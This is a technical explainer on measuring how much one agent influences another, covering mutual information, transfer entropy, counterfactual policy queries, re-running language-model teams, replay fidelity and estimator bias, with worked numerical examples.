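# Estimating how much one agent influences another from limited data and learned models

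## What is being estimated when one agent's influence on another is measured?

A measure of influence between agents is a number that expresses how strongly one agent's behaviour depends on another's. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts, such as a program in a simulated game, a robot, a language model working in a team, or a person. Researchers use this number during training as an influence reward, so that an agent learns to affect the others. They also compute it after training in an audit, which examines recorded or re-run behaviour to establish which agents influence which.

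Almost all of these measures come from information theory and take probabilities as input, such as how likely one agent is to take an action given what another agent did. An investigator can't observe these probabilities directly and must obtain them from a record of what the agents did, a copy of the program that runs one of them, or a model trained to imitate one. The resulting number depends on how the investigator obtained the probabilities as well as on the agents.

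### Policies, trajectories and partial observation

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setting. At each time step, every agent chooses an action, and the actions together move the environment from its current state to the next. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, observations and actions from one run.

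Agents in this setting observe only part of the state. In the games that Jaques and colleagues used, each agent sees a window of the map around itself and carries a memory of earlier steps. Influence is often possible only because agents have partial observations. In one of the games, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. A second agent could not see the apple but could see the first one move, and it changed its plans accordingly. Here the first agent is the source, whose influence is in question, and the second is the target, which may be influenced.

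### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(0.9) is shorthand for the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

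KL divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) describes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow a distribution p with a code designed for another distribution q. It is zero only when p and q are equal. Swapping p and q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

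Mutual information is the KL divergence between the way two variables actually occur together and the way they would occur if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and it has no direction, since X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

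### A target that copies nine times in ten

Suppose the source picks A or B with equal probability, and the target copies the choice 90% of the time. Seen on its own, the target also picks A and B equally often, so the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. Once one knows what the source did, the remaining uncertainty is

H(0.9) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits,

where 0.152 and 3.322 are the base-2 logarithms of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1. The influence, measured as mutual information, is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

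If the source instead picks A 99% of the time and the target responds to each action as before, the target picks A with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. The uncertainty about the target's action is then H(0.892) = 0.494 bits, and 0.469 bits remain once the source's action is known. The influence is 0.494 − 0.469, or about 0.025 bits, less than a twentieth of its earlier value.

The target's policy is the same in both cases. Mutual information, however, depends on both that policy and how often the source takes each action. It cannot exceed the smaller of the entropies of the source's and target's actions, so it is low when the source hardly varies. A source that picks A 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.081 bits.

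The same thing happens with learning agents. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured the mutual information between what an agent observed and what it did. One of their agents responded to a public signal by a fixed rule. Its mutual information still ranged from 0.004 to 1.000 bits across 100 repetitions, because the other agents produced the signal and it varied more in some repetitions than in others. A small value can therefore mean that the target ignores the source or that the source's behavior seldom changes. To distinguish these cases, Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend reporting the entropies of both variables alongside the mutual information.

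The mutual information of 0.025 bits is an average, over the source's actions, of the KL divergence between the target's probabilities after that action and its overall probabilities. Jaques and colleagues built their influence reward on this identity. When the source picks A, the divergence is about 0.0005 bits, since the target is doing what it nearly always does. When the source picks B, it is 2.44 bits. About 98% of the influence therefore comes from 1% of the time steps, which makes it hard to estimate from a short record.

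### Conditional mutual information and transfer entropy

Two agents may act alike because both can see the same apple. Conditional mutual information deals with this by holding a third variable fixed:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y once Z is known. Conditioning on Z can make this value higher or lower than the mutual information between X and Y. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives an example with two streams of zeros and ones. The source's stream is random, and the target's next value is 1 if its own last value and the source's last value differed, and 0 if they agreed. Neither stream's past alone provides any information about the target's next value, but once the target's past is known, the source's past provides 1 bit.

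Schreiber's transfer entropy is the conditional mutual information that results when Z is the target's own past:

T(X→Y) = I( Y(t) ; X(t−1), …, X(t−k) | Y(t−1), …, Y(t−l) )

Transfer entropy measures how much the source's past helps predict the target's next step beyond what the target's own past does. The history lengths k and l are the numbers of past steps of the source and of the target used in the calculation. Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction. If the copying target responds one step late to a source that chooses independently and with equal probability at each step, transfer entropy is 0.531 bits from source to target and zero from target to source.

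Conditioning on the target's history matters once the source becomes predictable. Suppose the source alternates between A and B, starting at random, and the target still copies the source's last action nine times in ten. The mutual information between the source's last action and the target's next one is still 0.531 bits. But the target's own last action is now a good predictor of the source's last action, so transfer entropy with a target history of one step falls to 0.21 bits. It falls to 0.12 bits with two steps and approaches zero as the history grows. Schreiber found the extreme case in a simulated chain of coupled units. After the chain had settled into a repeating two-step pattern, mutual information was 1 bit and transfer entropy was zero.

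Transfer entropy measures predictive dependence, which is how much knowing the source helps to forecast the target. Even a perfect estimate of it does not measure how much changing the source would alter the target. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) distinguishes these two quantities. A shared cause can produce predictive dependence by itself. If a third process affects the source before it affects the target, the source's past will help to predict the target even though neither affects the other.

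### Estimand and estimator

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. The estimand is the quantity computed from the true probabilities, and an estimator is a procedure that computes a guess at it from data. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) distinguishes the two by their inputs, which are a probability distribution for the estimand and a set of recorded numbers for the estimator. The simplest estimator, the plug-in estimator, counts how often each combination occurred and puts those frequencies into the formula in place of the probabilities.

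Some published estimates differ because they measure different quantities. The alternating source has a transfer entropy of 0.21 bits, 0.12 bits or nearly zero, depending on the history length. Each value is correct for its length, so more data will not remove the differences between them. Lizier and Prokopenko hold that the target's history should in principle grow without limit, and accept a finite history only for practical reasons. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) gives separate definitions for a fixed number of past steps and for the whole infinite past.

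Separately, the estimator has two kinds of error. One is variance, which is how much the estimate scatters from one sample to the next. For example, the source that picks A 99% of the time has a true influence of 0.025 bits. In a record of 100 steps, the probability that B never appears is 0.37, and the plug-in estimate is then exactly zero. The probability that B appears exactly once is also 0.37. If the target copied that B, and copied the As at about the usual rate, the estimate is about 0.03 bits. With two copied Bs it is about 0.06 bits, so the scatter is as large as the influence being measured.

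An estimator's bias is its average error over many samples. The plug-in estimate of mutual information can never fall below zero, so when two agents are independent, any chance imbalance in the counts raises the estimate above the true value of zero. Averaging the estimates from a thousand short records removes most of the variance but does not reduce this bias.

### What the investigator has to work with

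The size of these errors depends a good deal on the investigator's access to the target. That access can take three forms, and each requires the investigator to supply something different.

The easiest case is centralized access, where the investigator can query or re-run the target's actual policy. Two queries are enough for the copying target, which chooses A with 90% probability when shown A and 10% when shown B. The investigator can test B even if the source chose it only once in a hundred steps, by entering it as a counterfactual action, one that the source could have taken in the same situation but did not. The investigator still has to supply the source's action probabilities and the exact situation for the query. Jaques and colleagues point out that this situation includes the target's internal memory as well as what it currently sees.

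Influence is harder to measure between language models, because each action is a whole message and no one can list all the alternatives. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, sample alternative messages instead. They reset a team of language models to a recorded point, swap in one alternative, and let the remaining agents continue. The only remaining error is sampling error, provided that the record contains everything that affects the continuation, or that any random component missing from it can be redrawn from its proper distribution. They offer no guarantee when something relevant, such as the state of an outside website, is neither recorded nor redrawn, and they assume this is true of any system until someone shows otherwise.

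An investigator who cannot query the target may be able to train a model of other agents, a network that learns from observed behaviour to predict what the others will do next. The investigator can then query this model about counterfactuals, but its predictions may be wrong. Jaques and colleagues note that when the source's action affects the target only at the next step, the model must implicitly predict how the environment will change and what the target has in its memory, and the source may not be able to see either. Training data are also scarce for the cases that matter most. A model of the copying target that has seen 99 As for every B has had little chance to learn what happens after B. The same approach extends to conversation. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) computes a transfer entropy between speakers by comparing the probability of one person's next message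 when the other person's earlier messages are visible and when they are masked.

Often the investigator has only recorded behaviour. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) applies transfer entropy to the effect of a robot's actions on people's responses, and nobody can return a person to an earlier moment and have the robot act differently. The investigator must instead choose the history lengths and cut the record into samples. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each sample combines the target's action at one step with the recent past of both the source and the target. A record of 1,000 steps with histories of five steps gives 995 samples, and neighbouring ones overlap heavily.

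Pooling the samples also assumes that they come from the same distribution. Wibral and colleagues explain that estimating a probability requires some kind of repetition: many separate runs, an experiment that returns to the same conditions at known times, or a process whose probabilities stay constant throughout. With one long record and no planned repetition, the only option is to assume that the probabilities stay constant, but they change while agents are still learning.

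## How is influence computed when the other agent's policy is available?

With centralized access, the investigator reads the target's action probabilities from its policy instead of estimating them from counts. When the agents choose from a short list of actions, the investigator can calculate the influence at a single time step exactly. With language models, the investigator has to estimate it by re-running the team and sampling.

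### Querying the policy for actions not taken

Jaques and colleagues compute the influence of one action in five steps:

1. Store what the target sees, s, and the state of its memory, u.
2. Query the target's policy with the action a that the source took. The result is a probability p(y | a, s, u) for each action y open to the target.
3. Repeat the query for every other action that the source could have taken, leaving s and u unchanged.
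4. Average all these distributions, including the one for a, and weight each by the probability that the source takes that action. The result is the target's marginal policy, which describes what the target would do on average if it did not know the source's action.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the distribution from step 2 and the marginal policy.

In symbols, with the sum running over all the source's possible actions a′:

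influence(a) = D( p(y | a, s, u) ‖ Σ p(a′) p(y | a′, s, u) )

If there are several targets, their divergences are added together.

Suppose that, among situations that look the same to the target, the source goes north in 20% and stays where it is in the rest. The target goes north with probability 0.7 if the source does and 0.1 if the source stays. Its marginal probability of going north is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. When the source goes north, its influence is

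0.7 ln(0.7/0.22) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.78) = 0.52 nats.

When it stays, the same calculation gives 0.05 nats. The rarer action has more influence because it moves the target's behaviour further from its average.

Changing the weights in step 4 can change which action has more influence, even if the target's policy stays the same. If the investigator weights both actions equally, the marginal probability becomes 0.4, and the influence is 0.18 nats for going north and 0.23 for staying, so staying now has more influence.

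Even with access to the target's policy, the investigator also has to choose whose information the weights should reflect. The main formula in Jaques and colleagues uses the source's action probabilities given what the target sees, while the proof in their supplement conditions on all relevant background variables. These probabilities can differ a lot when the source sees more than the target. Suppose the source moves only when it sees an apple. Anyone who can see the apple can predict the source's action almost perfectly, so weights taken from the source's own policy fall almost entirely on the action it took. The marginal policy then nearly equals the conditional one, and the influence is close to zero. A target that cannot see the apple is less able to predict the action, so weights based on what the target sees can give a large influence.

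### Fixed memory and the order of moves

The target in these experiments is a recurrent network whose memory depends on the source's earlier actions. If that memory differed between queries, the comparison would mix the effect of the source's current action with the effects of its earlier ones.

Holding the target's memory fixed also keeps a shared past from being counted as influence. If both agents head north because they saw the same apple two steps ago, but the target ignores the source, changing the source's action does not affect the target, and the computed influence is correctly zero. Each query updates a recurrent network's memory, so the investigator has to start every query from a saved copy of it.

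The basic version compares actions within one time step, so the source must act first and the target must see that action before choosing its own. If the source could also respond to the target's action in that step, each choice would depend on the other, and neither could be swapped while the rest of the situation stayed fixed. Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into influencers, which act first and receive the influence reward, and the rest, which can only be influenced. They drop this restriction when agents communicate by messages, because a message sent at one step reaches the others at the next, so every agent can influence every other.

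### From single actions to mutual information

As with the copying target, averaging these divergences over the source's actions gives the mutual information. In the example it is 0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 nats. Because the source takes each action with the right frequency, an unweighted average over many recorded steps converges on the mutual information, averaged over the situations the agents encounter.

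This works only if the weights in step 4 match the source's actual frequencies. With equal weights, the long-run average in the example would be 0.22 nats instead of 0.14, and more data would not correct the error.

Access to the target's policy also reduces the scatter in the estimates. If we know the probabilities but use only the action the target took, we can compute the pointwise mutual information, ln[p(y | a) / p(y)]. When the source goes north, this is 1.16 nats if the target follows and −0.96 if it does not. Its expected value is again 0.52 nats, which the KL divergence gives directly because it uses the target's whole distribution.

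The remaining variation across actions and situations can be large. In a second experiment, where agents sent each other messages, Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps.

### Experiment I

Jaques and colleagues tested the centralized version as a training reward in two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and agents cannot harvest while cleaning. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, so agents that pick too many destroy the supply. Both games reward selfish behaviour in the short run and cooperation in the long run.

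The experiment compared three kinds of agent. The first was a standard reinforcement learner, trained with an algorithm called A3C. The second, the "visible actions" baseline, also received the other agents' actions as input, even when those agents were out of sight. The third, the influence agents, received both these actions and an influence reward. The baseline is important because seeing other agents' actions lets an agent respond to them, which might help even without the influence reward. It did help somewhat, but the influence agents eventually collected significantly more reward as a group in both games. In Harvest, only the influence agents learned to any reasonable degree.

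Each curve shows the best hyperparameter setting from a random search, run with five random seeds. In Harvest, the researchers excluded seeds in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer harvester makes it easier for the rest to do well. They also weighted the group's reward by how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still performed better by this measure.

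The experiment is evidence that the reward is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the KL formula, because the best agents in both games were trained with other measures. The best Harvest agents used pointwise mutual information, which has the same average as the KL formula, namely mutual information. The best Cleanup agents used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that has a different average. In Cleanup, the influenced agents were also rewarded for being influenced. Jaques and colleagues report that the choice of measure made little difference, which suggests that training needs only a signal that is high at the right moments.

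A smaller experiment tested the measure itself. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could release it or keep eating apples. The influence reward spiked at the step when the second agent opened the box, as it should. Agents trained with the reward opened the box in 88% of runs, while standard agents never opened it.

### Re-running a team of language models

In the games above, the investigator reads the target's probabilities one action ahead. In a team of language models, the effect of a message may appear only after several other agents have replied. C3, the reset-and-swap method of Chen and colleagues, therefore runs the remaining agents to the end several times for each alternative message.

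C3 mainly estimates credit, which is how much a message changes the team's final reward. The estimate is the average reward after that message minus the average after the alternatives. A message can have a lot of influence but no credit if it changes everything the next agent writes but never whether the answer is right. Both quantities can be computed from the same re-runs, and both depend on the reset faithfully restoring the state before the message.

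The reset is faithful when the trace is the state. For every message a that the investigator might insert, this requires that

P(what follows | insert a, recorded trace) = P(what follows | insert a, complete state).

Chen and colleagues call a system *recorded* if the trace contains everything relevant, including tool outputs, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next. They call it *resampled* if only a random component is missing and the re-run redraws it, which adds scatter but no bias, and *hidden state* if anything else is missing. Their own teams of agents, which solve mathematics problems, are recorded because each agent reads only the problem, fixed instructions and earlier messages.

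C3 tested its re-runs on a two-agent team in which one model writes a plan and the other writes the solution. It continued each of four alternative plans four times and ranked the plans by their estimated value. This ranking was compared with a reference ranking from a separate set of 16 continuations per plan. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.69. This is close to the practical ceiling, because rankings from two independent sets of 16 continuations correlated at only 0.73. A critic, a network trained on C3's re-runs to predict the value of a plan, reached only 0.29, and four times as much training data did not close the gap. However, the critic takes much less compute because it needs no re-runs at the points it scores.

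### When a reset is less faithful than it looks

Even a small piece of hidden state can make a restored run diverge from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The snapshots matched the recorded states exactly on every field they stored, but they did not store the position of the random number generator. The restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 states at a failure rate of 5%, and in 20 of 24 at a rate of 20%. Restoring the generator's position removed every difference.

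An investigator who wants to know what would have happened in a particular run needs to reuse that run's random numbers. For an average effect, fresh random numbers are enough (the resampled case), but each restored copy must draw its own. In the same experiment, five restored copies that shared a random seed agreed with each other in all 24 states while differing from the original run. Such agreement looks like a successful check, but the five copies contain only one sample of the tool failures.

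Language models also add noise. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) studied programming agents, whose surroundings include files that can't be restored from text alone. The experiment rebuilt these files by rerunning the recorded commands, then continued each run with a different model. In a control, the original model continued instead, at a setting that should make its output deterministic. One of the two models still departed from its earlier run in more than 90% of controls, and the other in about half.

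Without the controls, the results would have been misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, an early switch to the larger model changed later actions by 0.94, and an early switch to the smaller model changed them by 0.90. The corresponding controls came to 0.67 and 0.23, so the excess due to the switch was 0.27 for the larger model and 0.66 for the smaller one. The 0.27 is probably too low, because a scale that stops at 1 leaves little room above 0.67. An influence estimate based on re-runs needs the same kind of control, in which the investigator resets the team and changes nothing.

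An investigator can't save effort by inserting an alternative into an old log and keeping the rest. In the same experiment, only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the log still applied after an early switch.

Even for agents that only read text, feeding the text back in does not restore a model's state exactly, because rounding varies slightly with how the computer groups its calculations. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects estimates of how much a single word-piece changed the final answer. At points where the model was nearly undecided, re-feeding the text changed whether the estimate was positive, zero or negative 14 to 28 percentage points more often than a repeat run from the model's stored internal state did. The changes averaged out to about zero, and they vanished with software that fixes the order of the calculations. Average estimates are therefore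 fairly reliable, but a list of the most important moments is less so, because re-feeding changed which ones passed a threshold.

### Deleting an agent measures something else

A simpler experiment is to remove the source and see what changes. This measures the effect of the source's presence, while influence concerns its choice among possible actions. If an agent always sends the same essential instruction, its message has zero mutual information with anything because it never varies, yet the team may fail without it. If an agent's messages send the team down one of two equally good routes, removing the agent may leave the reward unchanged, even though its message determines which route the team takes.

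Chen and colleagues show that deletion also changes what the remaining agents read, often to something they would never see in normal operation. More re-runs do not reduce the resulting error in credit. The error is the same for every alternative at a given point, so it does not change their ranking, but it differs between points, which distorts comparisons between agents.

Of 150 points measured in a three-agent team, 52 had high influence and alternatives with different estimated values. At those 52 points, deletion's mean absolute error was 0.20 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled, so the mean signed error was only 0.02. Deletion may therefore look accurate in aggregate while giving the wrong answer for most individual messages.

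### The error that remains in influence estimates

Full access leaves sampling error, and for influence part of this error is a bias. Chen and colleagues estimate the mutual information between which alternative they inserted and whether the team succeeded. With the same number of re-runs for each alternative, the plug-in estimate is

H(overall success rate) − average of H(success rate after each alternative).

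Suppose each of the four alternatives leads to success 75% of the time, so the true influence is zero. Four re-runs of each might succeed 4, 3, 2 and 3 times. The overall success rate is then 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.562 nats. The average entropy within the alternatives is 0.454 nats, which is lower because small samples tend to look more one-sided than the distribution they come from. The estimated influence is the difference between the two entropies, 0.108 nats, instead of zero.

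This upward bias is approximately (n − 1)/(2C) nats, where n is the number of alternatives and C is the total number of re-runs. For four alternatives with four re-runs each, the formula gives 3/32, or 0.09 nats. The approximation is rough for samples this small. When the true influence is zero, the exact bias is 0.12 nats if the team succeeds half the time and 0.06 nats if it succeeds 95% of the time. With 16 re-runs per alternative, the formula gives 0.02 nats.

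Chen and colleagues argue that the estimate is still informative because success or failure is a coarse summary of the reply, and influence on the summary can't exceed influence on the reply. The true influence on the summary is therefore a lower bound, but an overestimate of it may exceed the influence on the reply, and always does when that influence is zero. Because they use influence to detect agents that ignore what others tell them, the bias matters most in the cases they want to detect.

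Using the full reply instead would not help, because sampled replies are almost never identical word for word. Each of the 16 re-runs would count as a different outcome, and the plug-in estimate would be ln 16 − ln 4 = 1.39 nats whatever the target did. A practical compromise is to compare final answers. With this measure and a standard correction for bias, influence in the three-agent team averaged 0.36 nats.

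Credit estimates do not have this bias, but they are noisy. With four alternatives, four re-runs each and a success rate of one half, a single credit estimate has a standard deviation of 0.29, on a scale where the reward is 0 or 1. Adding agents does not in itself increase this noise, but the effect being measured is smaller in a longer chain. When Chen and colleagues split the re-runs in half and compared the two rankings of the first agent's messages, the correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. Based on their variance figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly a hundred re-runs per alternative in each half to rank messages as consistently as the two-agent chain does with two.

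In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) found a similar limit for a single agent doing simulated household tasks. At each of 172 steps, Zhang re-ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then independently repeated the whole process. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the steps had a correlation of only 0.33. A few large effects can produce this pattern because they appear in both sets while the order of the many small effects changes. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The two sets took 27,520 re-runs, more than most audits could manage.

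Two sets of re-runs can also agree when both contain the same error. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead checks its method on synthetic systems where the true effects are known.

### Transfer entropy over long histories

The methods so far measure the effect of one action or message. Transfer entropy involves the whole past, and knowing both policies is not enough to calculate it directly. The policies give the probability of the target's next action given both agents' pasts. Transfer entropy also needs the probability given the target's past alone, which is an average over all possible source histories, and there are about 10¹⁵ of these with two actions and 50 steps.

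Sampling can replace the full sum. *Path Weight Sampling* (2022) introduced the idea for mutual information between whole trajectories, and Das and ten Wolde (2025) extended it to transfer entropy in *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling*. They simulate many joint trajectories of source and target. For each one, they freeze the target's trajectory and simulate alternative source histories alongside it. They weight each history by how well it explains what the target did. The weighted average of the target's next-step probabilities across these histories is its next-step probability given only its own past. Transfer entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio of the target's next-step probability given both its own past and the true source history to its probability given its own past alone.

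Most simulated histories soon fit the target poorly and carry almost no weight. When a few histories dominate, the method resamples the set in proportion to the weights, which discards poor histories and duplicates good ones. This keeps the computation required from growing exponentially with history length.

The source that alternates between A and B from a random start shows how the weights work. It has two possible histories, one starting with A and the other with B, and the target copies its last action with probability 0.9. Suppose the source started with A and the target has copied correctly each time. At first each history has weight 0.5, so the target's action has probability 0.5 given its own past and 0.9 given the source's history, and the log ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats. After one correct copy, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the next correct copy has probability 0.9 × 0.9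 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 given the target's own past, and the log ratio is 0.09 nats. After two correct copies, the log ratio is 0.01 nats.

The error in Das and ten Wolde's estimate, which they call exact and unbiased, shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows. With a limited number of alternative histories, a small bias remains because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. In a simple linear model, their method gave 0.0398 ± 0.0006 nats per unit of time, and their closed-form solution gives 0.0390. A nearest-neighbour estimator, which uses only the simulated data, gave 0.058 with long histories. In a nonlinear model with no closed-form solution, the new method gave 0.042 and the nearest-neighbour estimator 0.023. The nearest-neighbour runs with long histories used about a tenth as much data but took roughly 40 times as much computing time in the linear model. These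 comparisons show that an estimator working from data alone can be about 50% too high or too low, even on systems with only two or three variables.

*Mutual Information Rate* (2025) lists three requirements for path weight sampling: the input must be easy to simulate, the output must be easy to simulate given the input, and the probability of an output trajectory given the input must be easy to compute. Physical models written as equations meet these requirements, and *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) applies the method to several. Game-playing agents could meet them too. If the frozen trajectory consists of the target's actions, the weights can be computed from the target's policy, and the environment only has to be simulated. The method is harder to apply to language models. They assign a probability to every message, but almost any alternative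 history would make the target's exact words extremely unlikely, so nearly all the weight would fall on a few simulated histories.

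## How is influence computed from a learned model of the other agent?

An agent that cannot query the target's policy can train a network to predict the target's actions and query the network instead. The calculation stays the same, but the probabilities are estimates. A network can predict the target's actions well overall and still be wrong about how the source affects them.

### The model of other agents

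In the third experiment of Jaques and colleagues, each agent has its own predictor, which they call a model of other agents. It uses the same image-processing layer as the agent's policy, then its own layers, including a recurrent memory. At each step, it takes the agent's view of the map and the actions that all the agents have just taken, and outputs a probability for each action that each other agent might take next.

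Training requires only a record of what the other agents did. The loss at each step is the cross-entropy loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the action the target then took. This is 0.11 nats for an action predicted with 90% probability and 2.30 nats for one predicted with 10%. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities given its inputs.

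To compute its influence, an agent feeds the action it took and each alternative into this network, keeping the other inputs fixed, and compares the predictions using the same formula as in the centralized version. The agent does not play the alternatives in the game.

The target now responds one step after the source acts, so, as with messages, every agent can influence every other. The network therefore has to allow for changes in the environment and in the target's memory during that step. If z stands for everything the source sees and remembers, the network has to approximate

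p(y | a, z) = Σ P(s′, u′ | a, z) π(y | s′, u′)

The sum runs over everything the target might see (s′) and have in memory (u′) at the next step, and π is the target's policy. The network outputs only the total, but to predict it accurately, the network still needs enough examples to learn how the source's action changes what the target sees and how the target acts on what it sees.

Even a perfect network would compute a different quantity from the centralized version, so more training data would not close the gap between them. Suppose the source picks A and B equally often. The target copies the source's choice nine times in ten when it is watching, and picks at random when it is not. If the target watches half the time and the source cannot tell when, the probability of copying is 0.7 from the source's point of view, and the influence is 0.12 bits. An investigator who could see when the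 target was watching would find 0.53 bits in half the steps and zero in the rest, an average of 0.27 bits.

A model that predicts only the other agent's next action also misses effects that appear later. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best thing to predict about an opponent depends on the task. The next move is the best thing to predict in rock-paper-scissors, while later positions matter more in chess.

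### Experiment III

Jaques and colleagues tested the learned model in Cleanup and Harvest. Learning to predict other agents might help even without an influence reward, because it can improve the image-processing layer that the predictor shares with the policy, so they also trained agents with the same predictor but no influence reward. These agents did better than standard A3C agents, and the influence agents did consistently better than both.

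The final collective rewards for the different versions of the method were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier record) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence computed from actual policies | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion penalizes agents when their rewards differ too much from those of the group, so it requires agents to see each other's rewards. The learned-model agents beat its record in Cleanup but not in Harvest. According to the main text's discussion of this experiment, influence agents beat the earlier records in these environments. In Harvest, only the versions that used the agents' actual policies did.

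The scores are weak evidence about how accurate the influence estimates were. Agents with a learned model scored twice as high in Cleanup as agents with access to actual policies, and about half as high in Harvest. Estimation error alone can't easily explain both results, and the two versions also differed in other ways. In the best Cleanup setting with access to actual policies, only one of the five agents could receive the influence reward, while with learned models every agent could. The learned-model version also gave the reward only when the agent being influenced was in view, where Jaques and colleagues expected better predictions.

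The hyperparameter search is weak evidence that prediction accuracy mattered. The best settings for the influence agents weighted the prediction loss at 15.0 in Cleanup and 10.9 in Harvest. The weights were 1.3 and 1.7 for the comparison group, which did not use the predictions as a reward. This difference would be expected if a poor predictor made a poor reward, but a random search over several settings at once can't establish the reason for it.

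### Implied influence and predictive gain

The reward in this experiment is a KL divergence between two outputs of the same network. It can be called the *implied influence*, because it measures the influence the source would have if the network's predictions were true. The calculation does not use the target's actual response. Implied influence is never negative, and any difference between the predictions for different source actions raises it, whether or not the difference is real.

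A second estimate, the *predictive gain*, uses the actual responses. It requires two models: a full model q(y | a, z), which receives the source's action, and a baseline model r(y | z), which does not. The investigator applies both to held-out steps, which neither model saw in training, and computes

predictive gain = average of [ log q(y | a, z) − log r(y | z) ]

The two estimates agree when both models are perfect, but they can differ greatly otherwise. Take the target that copies nine times in ten, with a source that picks A and B equally often, so the true influence is 0.53 bits. Suppose the baseline correctly predicts that A and B are equally likely. The estimates then depend on the probability of copying that the full model has learned:

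| Learned probability of copying | Implied influence (bits) | Predictive gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

Implied influence rises with the model's confidence, even when that confidence is mistaken. Predictive gain is highest when the model is correct. In the first row, the model predicts that the target will usually do the opposite of the source. Its implied influence is exactly right, although its predictions are about as wrong as they could be at that level of confidence.

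If the target ignores the source and picks at random, a small model error raises the implied influence and lowers the predictive gain. For example, a model that learns a copying probability of 0.6 from chance patterns in its data implies an influence of 0.03 bits, while its predictive gain is −0.03 bits. A negative gain is a warning, because true influence can't be negative. Jaques and colleagues say an inaccurate model adds noise to the influence estimate, but when the target ignores the source, errors can only raise the implied influence, so averaging over many steps does not remove them.

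### How model errors enter the predictive gain

The effect of each model's errors on the predictive gain can be derived exactly. Let p be the true probabilities. For the full model,

log q(y | a, z) = log p(y | a, z) − log [ p(y | a, z) / q(y | a, z) ]

Averaged over what the agents actually do, the first term on the right is minus the entropy of the target's action given the source's action and the situation. The average of the second logarithm is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which we can call the error of the full model, E(full). The same steps apply to the baseline, so

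average of log q = −H(Y | A, Z) − E(full)

average of log r = −H(Y | Z) − E(baseline)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

predictive gain = I(A; Y | Z) − E(full) + E(baseline)

The predictive gain is therefore the true influence, minus the error of the full model, plus the error of the baseline. In the table's row for 0.99, for example, the true influence is 0.53 bits, the full model's error is 0.21 bits and the baseline's is zero, so the gain is 0.53 − 0.21 = 0.32 bits. The identity holds for the expected gain on new data from the same distribution. A gain measured on a finite set of held-out steps also includes sampling error.

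A weak full model makes influence look smaller than it is. The gain is negative when the full model's error exceeds the true influence and the baseline is good. This is likely when data are scarce, because the full model has more inputs than the baseline and so more to learn.

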